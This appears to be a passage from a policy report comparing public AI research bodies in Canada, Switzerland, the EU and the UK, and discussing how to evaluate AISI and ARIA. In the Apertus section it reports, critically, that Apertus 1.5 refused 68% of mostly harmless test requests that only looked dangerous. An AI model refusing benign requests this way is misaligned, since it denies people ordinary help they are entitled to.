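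Canadian law required the government to evaluate the strategy's second phase, worth C$443.8 million over the ten years to 2031. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers November 2020 to March 2025. ISED leads the strategy and its own audit branch carried out the evaluation, so it was less independent than the Turing's reviews by outside panels that UKRI appointed.

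The evaluators read documents and performance data, studied four projects, interviewed 38 people and used five surveys of companies and professors. They concluded that the strategy had helped make Canada a leader in AI research and training, and the institutes had met or beaten most of their targets. The table shows four of those targets.

| Measure | Target | First year with data | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
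| Active research teams at the institutes | 150 | 175 (2021/22) | 360 |
| Active partnerships | 250 | 314 (2021/22) | 357 |
| Graduates supervised by CIFAR chairs | 160 | 254 (2022/23) | 310 |
| CIFAR chairs | 135 | 113 (2021/22) | 129 |

The institutes had already passed three of the four targets in the first year for which the evaluation gives a figure, so meeting such low targets is weak evidence that the new money changed anything. Research teams doubled in two years, which is more informative, although the evaluators did not compare the institutes with similar groups that got no money from the strategy.

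Asked what would have happened without CIFAR's money, 42% of the chairs who replied said their research would not have taken place. About half said it would have been smaller, later or of lower quality, and 61% had considered a job abroad. These answers suggest that the programme helped to keep people in Canada, but the chairs had an obvious interest in its renewal.

The other evidence has a similar weakness. Every interviewee worked for the department, ran a funded organisation, held a chair or sat on an advisory committee. Only 25% of the institutes' industry partners answered the surveys, and Vector ran the survey of its own partners. The institutes' reports to the government were more positive than the survey results. Amii reported that all its partners had new or improved products, services or processes, while 53% of the companies surveyed across the three institutes had developed a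 new AI solution.

ISED acknowledged that many projects were too new to have results, and that the evaluators could not isolate this programme's effect because so many federal programmes support AI. The evaluators still found that a project to give AI researchers more computing power ran one to two years late, because many organisations had to agree on it and equipment was scarce. Coordination between the institutes and other programmes was mostly informal, and two of the three recommendations were about improving it.

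Canada's share of the world's top 0.5% of AI researchers, counted by where they work, also fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, which moved it from second place to sixth. The drop came mostly too early to count against the second phase, and other countries were expanding quickly. But it helps to explain how a country can meet all its domestic targets and still fall behind.

The evaluation has faults, but readers can check its response rates and question its conclusions. They could not do this with UKRI's announcement of the Turing's midterm review.

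The evaluators found that businesses were slower to benefit than researchers. The Dais' *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* had also argued that Canada's lead in research had not brought broad innovation or productivity gains. In its 2026 strategy, the government reported that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services and set a goal of 60% by 2034. The three institutes can train people and advise firms, but they are far too small to close that gap alone.

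### Can a public body train a general model?

Switzerland is the best-documented example, because the team behind its Apertus model has published the data, the code and much of the engineering record. The team released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from more than 1,000 languages.

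Training the larger model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The team used up to 4,096 chips at once on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. Isambard-AI could have done the run in about 46 days if nobody else had used it.

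Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The team built it by continuing to train the first models, and the new ones can also process images and audio, handle texts four times as long and reason step by step when asked. The main training runs took about 2 million GPU hours, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). But CSCS allocated 9 million hours to the whole project, because the team also needed computing power for experiments, later stages of training and tests, and some reserved chips stood idle.

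In Britain, BOLD's 3 million hours would cover the main runs of Apertus 1.5 but only a third of the whole project.

The Swiss team has not published a total cost. EPFL's *Apertus* puts CSCS's investment at over 10 million GPU hours, shared with other models. It lists the ETH Board as the other funder. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its chips, the 9 million hours for Apertus 1.5 would cost about £13.5 million, excluding salaries. A core team of 23 people worked on it, with more than 90 other contributors from Swiss universities and research centres.

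The table compares the larger Apertus models with two open competitors less than half their size, OLMo 3.1 and Gemma 4. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, made OLMo 3.1 and published its data and methods. Google released only the weights of Gemma 4. Xu and colleagues ran all four models without step-by-step reasoning.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
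|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

Apertus 1.5 is much better than the first version at mathematics, programming and following instructions, but it is still well behind Gemma 4, even on questions about Switzerland. On the four-choice science test, it did only a little better than guessing. The team also reported that it refused 68% of requests in a test of mostly harmless questions that look dangerous, up from 3% before the last stages of training. It got about 60% of short factual questions wrong, compared with 54% for the first version.

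Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, said Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). Its strongest results are in work that large companies neglect. Bilingual raters scored the smaller model's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh, at 77 out of 100. The first version scored 52, and two other European models scored below 4. The raters came from the team's own professional network but did not know which model had produced each translation.

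Apertus's openness also has practical value. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a news outlet in Basel runs it in its own newsroom. Both could have got better answers by running Gemma 4 locally, but they could not have inspected its training data. The Swiss results support arguments both for and against building a British model.

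Sharing a public machine caused problems that a company with its own data centre would not have. For about two weeks another project needed the whole of Alps, and the team could train Apertus only at night and at weekends. The team also had to download images from a vast number of websites. Some of these sites were on security blacklists, and internet providers blocked an address that CSCS shares with unrelated scientific projects. The team paused the downloads and built a stricter filter with CSCS. SOFAIR and BOLD, which also share public machines, face similar interruptions.

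BAAI's models have also mattered through the people who built them and the research it published. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Companies soon overtook it, partly with BAAI's own people. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, is also a founder of Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models that AISI has tested. The academy's later research has spread abroad through open publication. Apertus 1.5 turns images into tokens much as Emu3, a BAAI model from 2024, does, and the smaller Apertus now scores 79% at reading charts, compared with 69% for Emu3.

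In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can sell to it, even though the academy publishes its work openly. A public lab that depends on Nvidia's chips, as the British and Swiss ones do, is still exposed to US trade decisions even if it trains its own model.

### Europe's virtual institute

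The European Union is trying to link existing labs instead of building a new one. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from the EU's research programme, according to its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). RAISE has no central site, although supporters had called the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Science|Business described its core as a series of grant competitions. One is for materials science labs to form a network and write a shared research agenda, according to the Slovenian government's *AI in Science RAISE 2026*. A separate €600 million is for researchers' access to "AI gigafactories", the very large computing centres the EU plans, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*.

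In June 2026, more than seven months after RAISE was launched, the Commission was still looking for members of the academic board that will help to steer it (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). It had therefore chosen the pilot's first subjects before the board existed. A network of grants is quick to start and lets researchers keep their jobs, but the Commission will find it harder than the director of a single lab would to move people and money towards one promising idea.

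### Spending on one scale

The figures below are yearly averages, with two exceptions. ARIA's is its actual spending in 2025/26, and the Swiss figure treats the Apertus 1.5 project as a year's work. The conversions use rates of about $1.33, C$1.84 and €1.15 to the pound. The Canadian figure combines CIFAR's C$208 million over ten years with the C$60 million over five years that, according to Randall Anthony's *Ottawa forges ‘AI nation’ with dual focus on economic growth*, went to the three institutes. The American figure assumes that all 29 institutes get $4 million a year.

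| Body or programme | Per year | Per head | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAIR and BOLD | Up to £10m | 14p | Free computing time; money from universities and companies |
| The Turing's core grant | £20m | 29p | Project income, more than half of the institute's total |
| ARIA's four main AI areas | £39.5m | 57p | Robotics and other work that uses AI |
| Canada's institutes and CIFAR's AI programme | £18m | 43p | Money from provinces and companies; supercomputers |
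| US institutes | £87m | 25p | NSF's other AI grants; defence research; NAIRR |
| Swiss computing for Apertus 1.5 | £13.5m | £1.48 | Salaries; all other Swiss AI research |
| EU's RAISE pilot, over 2026 and 2027 | £47m | 10p | The €600m for computing; national programmes |
| BAAI | Unknown | Unknown | – |

The three British lines add up to about £70 million a year, or £1 per resident. That is more than twice the Canadian rate and four times the American one, but it does not mean that Britain spends more on AI research. The American total is the most misleading, because the institutes are a small part of the AI research that the federal government funds. Canada's total would also be higher if it included the provinces' support for Mila, Vector and Amii.

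Comparing individual labs is fairer. An American institute gets about £3 million a year, and Canadian institutes averaged £2.2 million each from their own federal grant, excluding money for CIFAR chairs. SOFAIR and BOLD can each expect up to £5 million. Both are well funded by the standards of university research.

Switzerland's figure per head is the highest because a country of 9 million people put so much of its public computing into one project. Britain could copy the project without spending on that scale. Apertus 1.5 used 9 million GPU hours, less than a fifth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, so the harder decision would be which researchers should give up time on it.

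## How can anyone tell whether a public AI lab is worth its money?

A public AI lab's value for money depends on what it achieves and what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. As of early December 2026, no published independent evaluation had established either for ARIA or the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### The tools

British auditors divide value for money into three parts. Economy means paying no more than necessary for staff, buildings and computers. Efficiency means getting as much work out of them as possible, and effectiveness means that the work achieves its purpose. A testing institute could hire cheaply and test many models quickly without making any of them safer.

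Reviews often concentrate on economy and efficiency because they are easier to measure. In *Independent review of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)*, Grant (2022) reported UKRI's estimate that its running costs were 2.9% of its budget, and found that its staff had grown by 21% in three years. But he did not examine in detail how well UKRI's research institutes performed.

The Green Book is the Treasury's guidance on judging a proposal before the government spends money on it. Officials compare several options, put a price on the costs and benefits where they can, and divide the benefits by the costs to get a benefit-cost ratio. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* acknowledged that decision-makers still gave this ratio too much weight. The Treasury rewrote the guidance in February 2026, including its advice on ratios, according to the update notes on HM Treasury's *The Green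 Book*. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* reported that officials should no longer require a minimum ratio and that a project with a ratio below one may still be value for money. This helps research labs, whose benefits are hard to price, but it also makes a poor project easier to defend.

The Magenta Book is the companion guide to evaluating a programme while it runs and afterwards. Evaluators usually ask how well managers ran the programme, what it changed and whether the change was worth the cost. DSIT's *Digital Growth Grant evaluation 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025* covers all three. Working out what a programme changed is the hardest part because it needs a fair comparison. *ATI Programme Impact Evaluation 2023-24 Technical Annex* (2026), on state support for aerospace research, compares funded companies with similar ones. That method works when a programme supports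 many companies, but it doesn't suit AISI because Britain has only one such institute.

Research funders also use panels of experts, stage gates and success factors agreed in advance. UKRI used expert panels for both reviews of the Turing.

| Tool | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the accounts | Errors, fraud and unlawful spending | Whether the research is any good |
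| Green Book appraisal | Unrealistic costs, ignored alternatives, a vague purpose | Unexpected discoveries and benefits nobody can price |
| Magenta Book evaluation | Changes the programme caused, if there is a fair comparison | Effects that appear after the evaluators finish |
| Expert peer review | Weak methods and unoriginal ideas | Blind spots that experts in a field share |
| Stage gate | Poor management, missing staff or partners | Slow ideas that would have worked later |
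| Agreed success factors | Whether the lab kept its promises | Whether the promises were ambitious enough |

Canada's institutes passed most of their targets in the first year with data, which is an example of the last problem.

### Why research is hard to judge

Research takes a long time to pay off. UKRI has commissioned a study of EPSRC's AI spending from 2013 to 2029 and expects the final report in 2029/30. SOFAIR's and BOLD's main grants could run until 2032, so even that report will come too early to judge them. Publication can add to the delay. The aerospace evaluators finished in August 2024, but their annex didn't appear until February 2026. RAND Europe's *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* describes its findings as a "snapshot" of the effects so far.

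The Treasury also gives less weight to later benefits, according to its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*. At 3.5% a year, the rate it adopted in 2003, a benefit of £100 in 20 years is worth about £50 today.

A few large successes often produce most of the benefit of research funding. Suppose the government funds 20 labs at £30 million each, and each has an independent 5% chance of a discovery worth £1 billion to Britain. The programme costs £600 million and returns £1 billion on average, so it is a good investment, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 labs fail. An evaluator who looked only at the results would then condemn a sensible decision. Looking at a single successful lab would also teach an evaluator little about whether the next one deserved funding.

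The third difficulty is working out what would have happened without the public money. EPSRC (2026) counts more than 1,033 active companies that grew out of research it funded, with over 31,000 employees and a combined turnover above £8 billion. These figures are evidence that the research has commercial uses, but some of the founders would have started companies anyway with other funding.

The same doubt applies to DARPA, ARIA's American model. *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026) reports that Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, asked whether DARPA had sped up technological progress. DARPA often takes credit for the internet, but Kealey pointed out that researchers at RAND and at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had separately developed its underlying method of sending data in packets.

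### The National Audit Office's 2026 study

The National Audit Office cannot legally question the merits of ministers' policies. It could ask whether AISI does its job economically, for example, but not whether Britain should have a testing institute.

The National Audit Office's closest study to the AI labs is *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure*, published on 13 March 2026. Research infrastructure means the laboratories, ships, databases and computers that scientists use. UKRI spent £1.17 billion on it in 2024/25. The auditors held 27 interviews with UKRI and DSIT officials, read internal documents and visited six projects, including the national supercomputer ARCHER2 and the National Quantum Computing Centre. The office's specialists also reviewed six business cases. None of the projects they visited was an AI lab, and the auditors chose them for variety, so the problems they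 found may be more or less common elsewhere.

UKRI's decision-makers made little use of benefit-cost ratios and chose between projects mainly on judgements of scientific merit, even though the economic sections of the business cases had taken considerable time to write. Those sections also did not explain how uncertain the expected benefits were. A benefit-cost ratio for SOFAIR would probably have been just as unhelpful, because nobody can estimate in advance what a new type of AI model is worth.

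The auditors were more critical of over-optimism. A 2021 business case for upgrading a research aircraft rated the project "very low risk" before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies. UKRI had spent £46 million of the £49 million budget when it decided in February 2026 to retire the aircraft. It expects to reuse about 81% of the new instruments on land or at sea. Research councils propose the projects they want funded, and the auditors found that UKRI had at first done too little to challenge the councils' estimates.

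The auditors also saw no evidence that UKRI had slowed or ended an infrastructure project to make room for a more important one until December 2025, when it dropped four that were still in preparation. The teams running 14 of the 24 projects under way that month reported that they expected to achieve their aims without major problems, but these were self-assessments, so the true number may be lower.

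ARCHER2 opened in November 2021, 18 months late, as the world's 22nd fastest supercomputer. It would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time, and it has since fallen to 88th. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 recommended a plan to replace the country's ageing machines, but the government did not publish one until July 2025. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its successor starts. These delays matter for the planned expansion of the AI Research Resource, because a supercomputer is useful for only about five years and a new grid connection can take several years to install.

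Ten days after the audit report, London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026), commissioned by UKRI, estimated that the machine had produced £4.2 billion in benefits, or £8.30 for every £1 of public money. The two reports are compatible, because a machine can be very valuable and its replacement still be late. But the estimate implies public costs of about £500 million, while the audit office's figures suggest that ARCHER2 itself cost roughly £75 million. The consultants probably included other spending, such as research grants. Dividing the benefits by the machine's cost alone would give more than £50 for every £1, so readers need to know what an evaluator counted as a cost.

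The auditors recommended more flexible funding, including paying for projects in stages. They praised the quantum centre for setting firm goals for its first five years and looser ones after that. The Treasury has since approved at least £287 million for the centre over ten years. EPSRC's stage gate for SOFAIR and BOLD follows the same principle over a much shorter period.

UKRI does not tell the operators of its facilities what to measure or how often to report. Some still measure and report well. The Arts and Humanities Research Council collects the same figures and written accounts from each of its creative technology labs every quarter, and meets the labs to avoid misreading the results. EPSRC could do the same for SOFAIR and BOLD at little cost.

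### Has anyone evaluated AISI or ARIA?

In September 2024 DSIT hired the research company Ipsos to evaluate AISI, under a contract that the tender site BidStats lists as DSIT's *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study* (2024). Ipsos was to propose several evaluation designs with prices and then carry out one of them, covering both how the institute worked and what difference it made. The contract was worth £374,532 and ran until 31 March 2026, according to DSIT's award notice (2024).

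No report from the Ipsos evaluation was public in early December 2026. An eight-month delay is not unusual for a government evaluation, and some findings may be sensitive, though the government could publish a shortened version. Peter Kyle also changed the institute's name and emphasis five months into the contract, so Ipsos may have had to judge it against aims that had changed. The contract cost only about 0.6% of AISI's budget for one year.

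The official account of AISI's performance is mostly a list of what it has produced. In its annual report for 2025/26, DSIT recorded that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and published its first trends report. These outputs don't show whether companies fixed any faults the institute found.

The government publishes evaluations of other AI programmes. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* gives early findings on a £7.4 million training scheme. The NHS AI Lab, which received £170 million from 2019 to speed up the safe use of AI in healthcare, had an independent evaluation in 2024. According to the Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, the evaluators read documents, interviewed people and visited sites, while health economists studied value for money. AISI would be harder to evaluate because it works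 with a few companies and handles secret information, but evaluators with security clearance could use the same methods.

London Economics also had a £265,000 contract to evaluate the AI Research Resource by the end of March 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. DSIT wanted to know whether the computers had led to more science, more skilled workers, wider use of AI and safer AI.

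In its annual report, ARIA measures itself mainly by its activity. It launched calls for eight new programmes against a target of seven, and answered 96% of its teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days. One of its four internal audits found substantial assurance in the controls it uses to monitor programmes. This is evidence that ARIA reviews its research regularly, but it does not show whether its judgements are right. An outside reviewer is examining the board's effectiveness, and ARIA will publish the findings in its next annual report.

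In late November 2026, the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page listed no recent or planned value-for-money study of ARIA or AISI.

### What to measure at a £30 million university lab

A hypothetical lab has the same budget, stage gate and aim as BOLD, with up to £30 million over six years to find cheaper ways to train AI.

| Question | At 18 months | At six years |
|---|---|---|
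| Has it found good people? | Posts filled and doctoral students started, compared with the plan | Where its researchers and graduates went next |
| Do its ideas work? | Results on small models, including failures, that another group has repeated | Whether a new method equals the usual one on a larger model at lower cost |
| Does anyone use them? | Outside researchers running its software | Companies, universities or public services using its methods |
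| Has it attracted support? | Cash and computing time received, compared with what partners promised | Whether it can continue without its original grant |
| What did the grant add? | A record of what its founders produced before the grant | Comparison with earlier output and with teams that lost the competition |

After 18 months, evaluators can tell whether the lab is well run and whether its early experiments are worth repeating at a larger scale. After six years, they can judge its main idea, but only if the lab specified the test in advance. "More efficient training" is too vague to serve as a test. A better one would be whether the method can train a model with half the computing power and match the accuracy of a standard model of the same size.

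EPSRC needs to record the baseline in the last row when the grant starts, because it would be hard to reconstruct years later. If the groups that formed the lab published 100 papers a year before the grant and 130 afterwards, the lab can claim credit for at most 30 papers a year, and fewer if its members would have won other grants.

Evaluators could also compare the funded teams with those that narrowly lost the competition, which had similar ambitions but did not get the money. There are too few bids for a statistical test, but following what the losing teams did next would still help evaluators judge whether the funded work would have happened anyway.

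To repay £30 million, the lab's methods would have to save British users at least that much, for example £100,000 each for 300 organisations. Savings by foreign companies would not normally count under the Green Book. This calculation leaves out the value of the researchers the lab trains, who may be its most reliable output.

### The value of one flaw found before release

Safety testing is harder to judge because its best result is that an attack doesn't happen. A year without a serious incident may mean that the testers did well, that criminals were not trying or that the country was lucky. The number of faults found is also ambiguous, because it may rise when models get worse or when testers get better.

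The following estimate of the value of one discovery uses four assumptions. They are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

- If the company released the model with the flaw, there would be a 2% chance of a serious attack within a year.
- The attack would cost Britain £1 billion.
- Fixing the flaw would halve the chance of that attack.
- The risk would be spread evenly over the year.

The expected loss without a fix is 2% of £1 billion, or £20 million, so halving it saves £10 million. The third assumption allows for attackers looking for another way in. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that one kind of attack took AISI about 40 times as long as before but still worked.

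The institute's work is worth £10 million only if nobody else would have found the flaw. The table shows how that value changes if someone else might have found it, and how many such discoveries a year would cover AISI's £66 million budget.

| What would have happened without the institute | Value of its discovery | Discoveries needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have found the flaw | £10m | 7 |
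| 50% chance that the company would have fixed it before release | £5m | 14 |
| 90% chance that the company would have fixed it before release | £1m | 66 |
| The company would have fixed it one month after release | £0.8m | 80 |
| The company would certainly have fixed it before release | Nothing | No number is enough |

The first two assumptions matter just as much. If the chance of an attack were 0.2%, every value would fall by 90%, and if the attack cost £10 billion, every value would be ten times higher. The calculation therefore cannot prove that AISI is worth its budget, but it can identify what an evaluator most needs to find out.

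The UK government says companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but it doesn't say how many of the flaws the companies already knew about. AISI could measure this by having each company give an independent body a sealed list of known flaws before testing. The body would then compare the list with AISI's findings. If the company had listed 30 flaws and AISI found 20, with 15 on both lists, five of AISI's findings, or a quarter, would be new to the company.

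The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The company found 15 of the institute's 20, or 75%. If it found the same share of all flaws, the 30 it found would be 75% of a total of 40. The two lists contain 35 different flaws, so both teams would have missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

Companies may also test more carefully because they expect AISI to check their work, in which case the sealed list would make the institute look less useful than it is. The list could also overstate the institute's usefulness if a company cuts its own testing and relies on a free public service.

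The estimate leaves out other benefits. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the trends report, a minister emphasised the scientific expertise inside government that lets it understand AI systems as they develop. Ministers who know what a model can do may prepare hospitals and banks for attacks even if the company never fixes the flaw. Evaluators could look for decisions that the institute's advice changed, though they would need access to confidential papers.

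### Do targets distort research?

Many scientists object that targets change the behaviour they are meant to measure, an idea often called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If a funder rewards researchers for publishing more papers, they may split one result across several. A target for the number of models tested could push AISI towards quick, shallow tests.

Targets can also discourage risk. Steven Chu, the physicist who set up ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, told Grove that researchers tend to work on what is sure to succeed to get a good progress report. European research bodies share some of these concerns. Many signed a 2022 agreement to judge research mainly through peer review, supported by numbers, according to SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on*. ERA Portal Austria's *Study shows growing progress on research assessment reform across Europe* (2026)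 reports that many are already moving away from a narrow focus on publications.

Chu's answer was to review projects more often and ask better questions. ARPA-E's managers discussed each project every quarter and wanted researchers to start with the parts that everything else depended on. If one of those parts failed, the agency stopped the funding but did not hold the failure against the team's next application. This approach removes much of the incentive to choose easy work, but it requires managers who understand the science and is easier for a small agency than for a research council with thousands of grants.

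ARIA is introducing interim measures of whether it brings new groups of researchers together, whether new technologies start to emerge, and whether other funding follows its own. The third is the easiest to count. ARPA-E's projects attracted $1.8 billion of private money between 2009 and 2016, which helped the agency survive attempts to abolish it. One of ARIA's partners has helped start 26 companies, which have raised more than £7.5 million. Kealey warned that public grants can replace money companies would have spent anyway, so an evaluator would need to ask investors what they would have done without ARIA. A target for private money would also favour research that investors already like.

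George Freeman, a former science minister who supported ARIA's creation, wants its leaders to explain their strategy and performance to parliamentary committees, without giving ministers control of its projects. Pippy James, now ARIA's deputy chief executive, argued that an agency whose projects all went to plan would be unlikely to achieve the large advances Parliament wanted. That is a good reason to tolerate failed projects, but not to leave ARIA as the only judge of which failures were worthwhile. An independent panel could examine a sample of failed projects each year without setting targets.
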